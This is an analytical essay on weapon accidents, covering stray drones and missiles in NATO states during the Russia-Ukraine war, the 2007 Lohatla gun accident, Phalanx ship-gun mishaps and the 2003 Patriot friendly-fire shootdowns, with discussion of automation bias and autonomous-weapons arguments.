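In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Baltic ports from which Russia exports oil. Within roughly 48 hours, drones came down in all three Baltic states. The first crashed into a frozen lake in Lithuania, about 20 km from Belarus, and exploded. Another exploded in the Krāslava region of south-eastern Latvia at about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 that night a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. According to Military Times, nobody was injured at Auvere and the plant's output was unaffected, although Estonia's military commander was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives.

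Four days later at least two drones crashed near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland. One had a live warhead, which the Finnish authorities destroyed in a controlled explosion. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic interference, which Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also thought was a possible cause.

Over the following months the drones did little damage but had serious political consequences. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, about 40 km inside Latvia, and damaged four empty tanks. If the tanks had been full, the same navigational error could have caused a serious fire. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the failure to shoot the drones down, and a week later the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, announced that she would resign too. The crisis had exposed existing tensions in the coalition, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes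 inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

Governments agree more about the interference than about its purpose. Ukraine's foreign ministry told Kyiv Independent that Russia redirects the drones into the Baltic states "on purpose", and Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, made the same accusation. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reported in November that Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, while the NATO countries mostly hold Russia responsible because it started the war. In March Western officials were still describing the crashes as accidents, and Military Times wrote that it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or only defending its ports.

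The second explanation requires less of Russia. Its forces can keep a drone away from a port just by giving it a false position, but to send it to a chosen place in Estonia, they would also need to know where it was heading and control the size and direction of the error. The Lithuanian military specialist Vaidotas Malinionis proposes an intermediate explanation, that Russia only disrupts the drones' navigation and then exploits the incidents to pressure its neighbours. No public evidence establishes which explanation is correct.

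### Russian drones and missiles in Poland and Romania

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland over about seven hours. Counts range from about 20 to more than 30. The drones carried no explosives, and one got more than 200 km from the eastern border before it crashed near Elbląg. NATO aircraft shot down up to four. Several airports closed for the night, and the only damage on the ground was to one house. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which an ally can do when it considers its security threatened, and on 12 September NATO began a new operation, Eastern Sentry, to defend its eastern members.

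Nobody has established Russia's motive. Separate malfunctions probably don't explain so many drones crossing in one night, but interference with satellite signals could have sent a whole group off course together. If Russia sent them on purpose, the crossing was a hostile act rather than a loss of control.

Romania's worst incident involved a drone that had barely strayed. Russia regularly attacks Ukrainian ports on the Danube, just across the border from the Romanian city of Galați. At about 2 a.m. on 29 May 2026, a Geran-2, a Russian single-use attack drone, hit the roof of a ten-storey block of flats in the city. Romania's intelligence service found that the drone's entire payload had exploded, according to Romania Insider's *Ukraine war*. A woman and her child went to hospital with minor injuries, and about 70 residents had to leave the building.

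This was the first time a Russian drone had injured anyone in Romania. Hindustan Times' *NATO member Romania says Russian drone hit block of flats* reported that the defence ministry had by then recorded 28 breaches of Romanian airspace by Russian drones and 47 finds of fragments. Twelve of those finds dated from the first five months of 2026 (i24NEWS, *Russian drone hits Romanian apartment building, injuring two*). So the chance that any one stray would hurt someone was low, perhaps one in fifty, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. Much of the debris had landed in the thinly populated Danube Delta, and some of the drones carried no explosives. In August, for instance, one came down in a walnut tree about five metres from a house in Vrancea County, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 300 metres before finding that it carried no explosives (Popescu,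 2026, *Drone crashes near home in Romania's Vrancea County*). Villagers had noticed a strong smell of fuel, so this drone had probably not run out.

Romania closed the Russian consulate in Constanța and expelled the consul. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, claimed that the Galați drone was Ukrainian and asked for the wreckage, which Romania refused to hand over. Romanian officials had identified the drone partly from a Cyrillic inscription. They did not publicly explain why it hit the building.

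In November 2022 a Ukrainian air-defence missile went out of control, flew an even shorter distance off course and hit a grain facility in Przewodów, eight kilometres inside Poland. It killed two people, apparently the only deaths from a stray weapon in a NATO country during the war. Limited endurance could not have prevented this or the explosion in Galați, because both places are so close to the fighting that a weapon with enough fuel for its mission also had enough to reach them.

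The table lists some other strays, with the cause where officials have given one.

| Date | What came down, and where | Distance strayed | Damage | Cause and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Russian Kh-55 cruise missile, near Bydgoszcz, Poland | Through Belarus to northern Poland | None reported; a horse rider found it in April 2023 | Probably an accidental deviation; political row in Poland over the failure to track it |
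| July 2025 | Gerbera drone with 2 kg of explosives, Gaižiūnai, Lithuania | About 100 km from Belarus | None; specialists made the explosives safe | Not established; Lithuania found the remains four days later |
| August 2025 | Russian drone, probably a Geran-2, Osiny, Poland | About 100 km | Village buildings, no injuries | Not established; radar had not detected it |
| May 2026 | Ukrainian decoy drone, Samsun, Turkey | Across the Black Sea | Two buildings, no injuries | Probably a malfunction |
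| July 2026 | Russian Kh-101 cruise missile, Tarnawa-Kolonia, Poland | About 100 km from Ukraine | A crater 10 metres wide in a field | Not established; Poland decided to raise it at NATO's council |
| August 2026 | Probable Ukrainian decoy drone, Kardam, Bulgaria | 100 metres inside Bulgaria | None, though it exploded 200 metres from a gas pipeline's compressor station | Ukraine denied targeting Bulgaria, which decided to raise it at NATO's council |

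None of these incidents had led to fighting between Russia and a NATO country by late November 2026, which supports the view that governments can tell a stray weapon from an attack. But the incidents involving empty oil tanks, a chimney, a car park beside a student residence and a field next to a compressor station were near misses of a sort, and they were due to luck rather than anything the governments involved did.

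### Shooting strays down

A government can try to shoot a drone down before it runs out of fuel, but its pilots often have to decide, as the Scorpion crews did in 1956, whether firing would endanger people below. On 13 September 2025 two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone for about 50 minutes. The pilots had permission to fire but didn't because of the risk to people and property below, and the drone flew back into Ukraine. On the night of the Galați explosion the pilots again had permission, but the drone was flying so low that radar lost it as it entered the city, according to Hindustan Times.

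Air forces have since had more success shooting drones down. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first time NATO aircraft had done so there. Officials waited until they thought it was safe to fire without endangering people on the ground, and the wreckage landed in a field. Ukraine apologised. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said he had told Ukraine to keep its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", Action News Jax reported. On 24 July an Italian Eurofighter fired at a drone over Romania and missed. A Romanian F-16 then destroyed it, and Romanian pilots shot down two more over the next two days.

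These cases show that an outside party can sometimes end a drone's flight well before its fuel runs out, even when its owners cannot. Doing so requires radar coverage, aircraft ready to take off, open ground underneath and a missile that hits. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 November 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russia, and that the authorities in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia told some residents to seek shelter. An Italian Eurofighter fired one missile at a drone over Lithuania and missed, then had to return to base with a technical fault before it could try again. The drone flew on through Latvia and Estonia into Russia, and nobody could establish where it had come from or whether it was carrying explosives.

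## The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla and the Phalanx ship gun

Most of the stray aircraft and drones flew for minutes or hours before they did damage, which gave governments time to try to stop them, but a rapid-firing gun allows almost no time. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape, and killed nine soldiers in about two seconds. Headlines such as Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) helped give the accident its reputation as a robot killing.

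### Two seconds of firing

The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a Swiss design with two 35 mm barrels that the South African army calls the Mark V. Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight guns had stood in a line, 20 metres apart, while their crews fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The crews had set the guns to manual, so they aimed each one at its target and then clamped its barrels in position.

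The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 explosive shells along the line of guns. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported from the same speech that the shells came from the soldiers' right and that some of the injured lost right hands or right legs.

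The official figures for the length of the burst don't match the gun's rate of fire. Lekota's written statement gives it as under a second, and Mail & Guardian quoted him as saying one-eighth of a second. But each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second. At that rate, 15 to 20 shells take about two seconds, and an eighth of a second is long enough for only one. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives another version of what Lekota told parliament, in which the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, but eight shells would take less than one second. The gun therefore probably fired either 15 to 20 shells in about two seconds or eight in just under one.

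The first newspaper reports described a gun out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that it turned through 360 degrees, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. They blamed a "computer gremlin". Firing 500 rounds from two barrels would have taken about 27 seconds. Their story went to press within a day of the accident, and the official account contradicts it on the number of shells, the size of the magazines and the direction of fire.

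### A broken part or a software fault?

Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, was the main source of the software theory. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun of this kind go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s, when his company was working on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against putting the gun under fully automatic control. His account of the trials is first-hand evidence that the gun could swing wildly, but a mechanical fault could have caused that as easily as a software error.

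Other experts doubted the theory from the start. Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, suspected a jammed shell had gone off and ignited other ammunition, and said the incident was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

The army's board of inquiry also found a mechanical cause, though a different one. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported the board's finding that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever, apparently the one that switches between hand and motor drive. The board's engineers learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to maintain the part. According to Engelbrecht, the police investigation also blamed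 a mechanical fault and ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

The cause was therefore very probably mechanical. Some doubt remains because outsiders had to rely on the minister's summary of the inquiry. A week before he gave it, his spokesman said the army was unlikely to release the whole report, and an opposition party accused the minister of hiding something (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). Young still thought somebody had been negligent. From what he had heard, the gun had no end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and would also have cut off its electric and hydraulic power.

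Even if Young was right about the software, the gun at Lohatla was not an autonomous weapon, because the crew had aimed it by hand at a target on a firing range. The accident is still relevant to the endurance argument, since a gun runs out of ammunition whatever caused it to malfunction.

### How much the magazine limited the harm

It isn't clear what stopped the gun. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) says it ran out of ammunition. Lekota's statement doesn't say why the firing ended, but gives the capacity of each magazine as 137 rounds. A full magazine would have lasted one barrel about 15 seconds. If the gun ran out, its magazine must have been nearly empty when the gun began to swing. Otherwise something else ended the burst, perhaps a soldier letting go of the firing control, and the size of the magazine made no difference.

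Nine people died, whichever account is right. Limiting ammunition would have prevented the deaths only if the army had loaded no more than a handful of shells at a time. That would have made the gun useless for the exercise, in which other crews had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun. End-stops would have protected the soldiers without reducing the gun's ammunition, because they would have stopped it from turning towards the soldiers.

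The inquiry also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A random selection of eight of the 48 would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one gun with a sheared pin. Yet all eight guns had fired without trouble in an exercise shortly before the accident, so ordinary use was a poor way to find the fault.

After the accident, the army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board wanted the guns inspected, redesigned and tested again before they returned to normal use. This probably did more to prevent a second accident than any limit on ammunition, since a crew can refill a magazine in minutes. The army kept the guns. Army Technology, which calls the fault a design flaw, later reported an order for spare parts. Mining Weekly's *German group to upgrade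 SA air defence artillery* reports that the German company Rheinmetall won a contract to modernise the army's air-defence artillery.

### The Phalanx accidents

Phalanx, unlike the Lohatla gun, is a supervised autonomous weapon. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radar, and warships have used it since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. When the crew switch it to automatic, it searches for incoming objects, tracks them and fires unless the crew stop it. Four accidents involving Phalanx are well documented.

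| Date | Ship | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1983 | USS Antrim | In an exercise off the US East Coast, the gun hit a target drone at close range. Wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship and started a fire. | One civilian instructor |
| 13 October 1989 | USS El Paso | The gun hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima. | One officer |
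| 25 February 1991 | USS Jarrett | During the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. Jarrett's gun fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit Missouri. | None |
| 4 June 1996 | JS Yūgiri | In an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing its target. | None; both crew members ejected |

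Not all four accidents were the fault of automatic targeting. Antrim's gun hit the right target, and a gun with a human gunner could have caused the same accident. Yūgiri's gun either locked on to the aircraft instead of the target or followed the tow cable up to the aircraft. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

The accidents on El Paso and Jarrett look more like specification failures. The designers wanted a gun that would fire at anything that moved like an incoming missile, and a falling drone or a cloud of metal strips could apparently fit that description. Neither gun accounted for the friendly ship beyond the target. So only one of the two deaths, that of the officer on Iwo Jima, happened because a gun fired at a target it had selected itself. The death toll was also low partly by luck, since the Intruder's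 crew might not have ejected in time and the rounds that hit Missouri might have struck people.

Limited endurance played little part in these incidents. Phalanx runs on the ship's power, so it can stay on as long as the ship has electricity. Its ammunition is a much tighter limit. Current versions hold about 1,550 rounds and fire 75 a second, so they would run out after about 21 seconds of continuous firing. The fatal burst from El Paso was much shorter than that.

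### Bogosian's argument about accidents

Kyle Bogosian, a writer who once served in a field artillery unit, argued in 2019 that accidents are a weak reason to oppose autonomous weapons. Soldiers also make fatal mistakes, and he thought it was unclear whether automation would cause more or fewer. He expected machines to become more reliable than people in the long run, so a campaign against autonomous weapons now might delay safer ones. He wanted critics to worry less about accidents and more about who would control such weapons in a domestic struggle for power.

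He added that even if autonomous weapons did cause more accidents, they might save more lives by keeping soldiers out of danger, and he used Phalanx as his example. He counted two accidental deaths, which matches the record above. He then took four American ships that carried the gun and had suffered fatal incidents. An Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark with missiles in 1987, suicide bombers attacked the Cole in 2000, and the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in 2017. In all, 71 of about 1,000 crew members died. Bogosian supposed that without Phalanx, the four ships would have needed 18 manually operated guns in place of nine automated ones, and therefore 36 more sailors. At the same death rate, the expected number of extra deaths is

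36 × 71/1,000 ≈ 2.6,

which he gives as 2.5. That is slightly more than two, so he concluded that Phalanx had probably reduced accidental deaths.

Looking only at ships on which people died is reasonable, because extra sailors on a ship where nobody died would have added nothing to the total. Bogosian also left out that manned guns have accidents too, which would have helped his case. The gun at Lohatla had a crew of four. In 1989 an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship Iowa, which also carried Phalanx, killed 47 sailors.

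Other parts of the calculation are weaker. The Stark's class normally carried one Phalanx and the other three ships' class carried two, which makes seven Phalanxes, not nine. Replacing each Phalanx with two manual guns, each with two sailors, would have added 28 sailors and about 2.0 expected deaths, the same number that Phalanx killed. The estimate also assumes that the extra gunners would have died at the same rate as everyone else on board. But the sailors who died on the Fitzgerald and the McCain were in sleeping compartments that flooded, so a gunner's risk would have depended largely on where he slept.

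Bogosian also calls all 71 deaths accidental, although 54 were due to the attacks on the Stark and the Cole. With only the 17 collision deaths, his method gives about 0.6 expected deaths among 36 extra sailors, and Phalanx comes out worse. It is reasonable to count the attacks, since a sailor who stays ashore is safe from missiles as well as collisions, but then the comparison is about lives saved overall and should include any that the gun saves by shooting down missiles. This could easily matter more than the number of gunners. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby when the missiles hit, and 37 people died. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen.

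Besides automating the gun or seating sailors beside it, a navy could have an operator inside the ship approve each target on a screen, which would need few extra people. Bogosian himself pointed out in an earlier post that remote control keeps soldiers out of danger just as full autonomy does. There is a good reason to let Phalanx fire without approval, though. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1,500 metres in five seconds, and a person who needs several seconds to decide may be too late. A weapon that searches for tanks or radars for hours is under much less time pressure, so the case for removing human approval from it is weaker.

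The numbers are also too small to settle the matter. If the deaths are independent, a count of two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying average anywhere from 0.2 to 7. Bogosian's estimate of 2.5 is no more certain, because more than half of the 71 deaths come from the attack on the Stark. If those missiles had missed, his method would have given about 1.2. Nobody can calculate an accident rate either, because it is unclear how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode. Still, his calculation does show that two deaths in four decades are weak evidence against Phalanx.

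We can learn even less from these cases about weapons that search wide areas. Phalanx stays on its ship, its rounds are effective only to about 1,500 metres, and it usually operates over open sea, where few harmless objects fly fast towards a warship. Its short range limits the damage it can do, as does the fact that a sailor who sees it go wrong can switch it off. A loitering munition over a town has neither safeguard and will come across many more things that resemble its target.

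### Telling friends from enemies and civilians

Bogosian's other main argument is that armies won't adopt machines that can't tell enemies from civilians. He says an army won't adopt a machine that can't distinguish friendly uniforms from enemy ones, because it would kill the army's own soldiers. He adds that a machine that can tell those uniforms apart as well as a person can also distinguish enemy uniforms from civilian clothes.

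Phalanx is a counterexample to the first step. It assesses whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could hit the ship, but it does not use the coded radio signals that identify military aircraft as friendly. Navies bought it anyway, and they rely on their crews to hold fire when friendly aircraft are near, a safeguard that failed on the Yūgiri. Armies have also laid millions of landmines, which cannot recognise anyone. The US Army's Patriot missiles, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, are another reason to doubt that armies insist on reliable recognition first.

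Lohatla also suggests that an army may adopt a weapon without knowing about its faults. South Africa had used these guns since 1991, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had never passed on what it knew about the pins.

The step from recognising friendly uniforms to recognising civilians is also doubtful. An army knows what its own soldiers wear and roughly where they are, and it can give them radio beacons, whereas civilians carry no beacons and may wear anything. Suppose a village contains 20 friendly soldiers, 30 enemy fighters and 150 civilians. A weapon that attacks everyone without a beacon would spare the 20 soldiers but attack all 150 civilians along with the enemy fighters.

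Bogosian could answer that he had in mind a machine that recognises enemy uniforms, which would leave the villagers alone. That would work against a regular army in uniform, but not against insurgents in ordinary clothes, whom a machine would have to identify by what they carry or do. A farmer with a long tool can look like a man with a rifle. A machine that targets uniforms could also attack enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whom the law of war protects.

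He also argues that armies have their own reasons to avoid killing civilians, and that undisciplined armies would do less harm with machines that follow orders than with soldiers who don't. That is plausible if commanders want to protect civilians but their troops disobey. But commanders who care little about civilians have no strong reason to pay for a machine that can recognise them.

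## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. This happened even though armies have strong reasons to spare aircraft on their own side, and those aircraft carry transponders that identify them as friendly. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the radar had tracked it.

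A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for its crew and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode makes it a supervised autonomous weapon, like the Phalanx gun. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies that high, but Patriot's targets share the sky with friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought its software too "brittle" for this, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

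When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to control every step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much after that war.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM, which home in on radar signals.

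### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded query and got no reply, so they fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

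The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found several contributory causes. One was the criteria that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. These were hand-written rules, unlike the learned image recognition in some later attack drones. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This was a specification failure, since the software correctly applied rules that didn't distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft.

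The missing reply probably resulted from a power supply failure in the Tornado's transponder, known as an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which set off no warning in the cockpit. The transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Patriot's software made this aircraft malfunction more dangerous by counting the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The specification was at fault here too, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no reply.

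The allies also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but this battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may have made it harder to get the code, and it kept the crew from seeing the wider picture of which aircraft were where. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired without human approval. The lack of a direct link was a control failure, because a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly and hold fire.

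The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise general threats rather than false alarms. This was also a control failure, since the crew could have held fire but lacked the training and information to see why they should.

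Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. He may have started counting later than the inquiry did. The inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure deserves more weight. But even a minute is short for a crew that has to find out by relayed radio whether a friendly aircraft is nearby.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's conclusion that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Whoever planned the Tornado's route home had also failed to allow for the position of the Patriot batteries.

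### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. An American official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

It isn't clear whether the battery would have fired. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that it had "prepared to fire" and that the F-16's response might have saved "the crew's lives". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but gives no source. A radar lock alone does not show a launch was coming. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of other pilots who escaped a Patriot's lock by dropping chaff, manoeuvring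 hard and calling radar planes to intervene.

The HARM worked as intended and hit the radar the pilot had chosen, but he had apparently mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. A HARM's short flight doesn't help when the person firing it has already picked the wrong target. The Patriot's lock suggested that the problem behind the Tornado's loss might not be a one-off.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

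On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala, on his way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, when Patriot's computers reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that no missile existed and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. Scharre adds that the interference may have come from crews placing their radars in a non-standard arrangement. If so, this was probably a specification failure, because the equipment was working but its designers had not prepared it for those conditions.

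The officer in charge at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at any target that the computer has already classed as a threat. He either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed White.

The order led to another specification failure, since the system did what the officer told it to do but not what he wanted. It also defeated the new safeguard of standby, which was supposed to give people time to check a target, because ending standby also launched the missile.

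Accounts differ on why the missile hit the F/A-18. Hawley says it was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target, and that the seeker locked on to the nearby jet because there was no ballistic missile to find. But in his 2007 report, he had written that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Central Command's published findings support that earlier account. A Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database says that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still didn't know why the missile had hit the jet.

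Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters because he had not done so, and decided that he had enough evidence after launch to realise the mistake. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the officer and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain how.

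The failure to abort was a control failure, and the missile's short flight made it more likely by leaving people very little time to call it off. The short operating life that counts as a safeguard in the endurance argument can therefore also make a weapon harder to stop.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement without checking it properly. In his 2007 report, Hawley says it leads people to watch the machine less closely and go along with its recommendations. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to study the shootdowns, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens all day, and an operator who suddenly has to act has little time to work out what is happening in the airspace.

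The crews' training made this worse. An Army board criticised their "rote drills", in which they practised procedures but seldom had to judge whether the computer was right. Hawley says the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews after the 1991 war. He had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a personal interest in showing that the accidents were predictable. But the British inquiry also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reached much the same conclusion.

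Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, however, because the Patriot crew had very little evidence against the computer's judgement. They had a warning on the screen, no reply to their query and no view of the wider airspace. They could have doubted the computer on general grounds, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions that left them dependent on the computer.

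One of those decisions was to run Patriot as if most of what it detected would be hostile. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile engaged.

This makes a big difference to how far a crew should trust an alarm. Let *N* be the number of friendly sorties, *q* the chance that any one of them leads to a mistaken shootdown, and *m* the number of enemy missiles engaged. Then

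share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft = *Nq* / (*Nq* + *m*).

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties make *q* about 1 in 20,500. With nine enemy missiles, the share is 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, which Hawley called unacceptable in a 2007 report. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. The Army had prepared the crews and equipment for that kind of war, and they would have seemed highly reliable in it.

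Patriot did well at its main task of intercepting incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were likely to land, a Central Command spokeswoman said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The three friendly-fire deaths must therefore be weighed against the lives Patriot saved, though nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed.

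### Were these "normal accidents"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents". They happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to another before people can step in.

His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down, somebody had left a valve in the backup system closed, and another valve stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators then took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve, because its indicator light had also failed.

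Scharre applies the theory to Patriot, and the numbers give it some support. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries. If every one of the 41,000 sorties had come within range of every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. Suppose that each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown. The chance of at least one shootdown would then be

1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 92%.

The estimate of 2.5 million possible encounters is only rough, because most aircraft never flew near most batteries, while some passed the same battery repeatedly. The Defense Science Board also put the number in the millions.

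Three safeguards failed when a Patriot shot down the Tornado: the software that identified the target, the IFF and the human operator. Scharre calls them "separate, independent systems", but the British findings show that they were closely connected. A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the software from classifying the aircraft as a missile, and the crew relied on both the IFF and the software. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 times if one failure always causes the other two. The true rate for Patriot lies somewhere in between, and treating its safeguards as independent would make it seem much safer than it was.

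The Tornado's loss may also have been foreseeable. The Defense Science Board said that the IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", since it had shown up in many training exercises. Earlier tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified targets. The F/A-18's loss fits Perrow's theory better, because the missile was launched only because a false track, a new standby procedure and a misunderstood order coincided, and White's jet may have been in its path by chance.

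*Machine Failing* (2024), an article by Ding, uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases and explains them by how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements at the start and leaves most realistic testing until the end, when it is too late or too expensive to redesign the weapon around what its operators can do. This account is more hopeful than Perrow's because a procurement process can change.

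### The reply from high-reliability research

Researchers such as Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe study organisations that run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" include air traffic control centres, aircraft carrier flight decks and nuclear submarines. Their staff stay wary when everything seems to be going well, and try to catch small errors before they grow.

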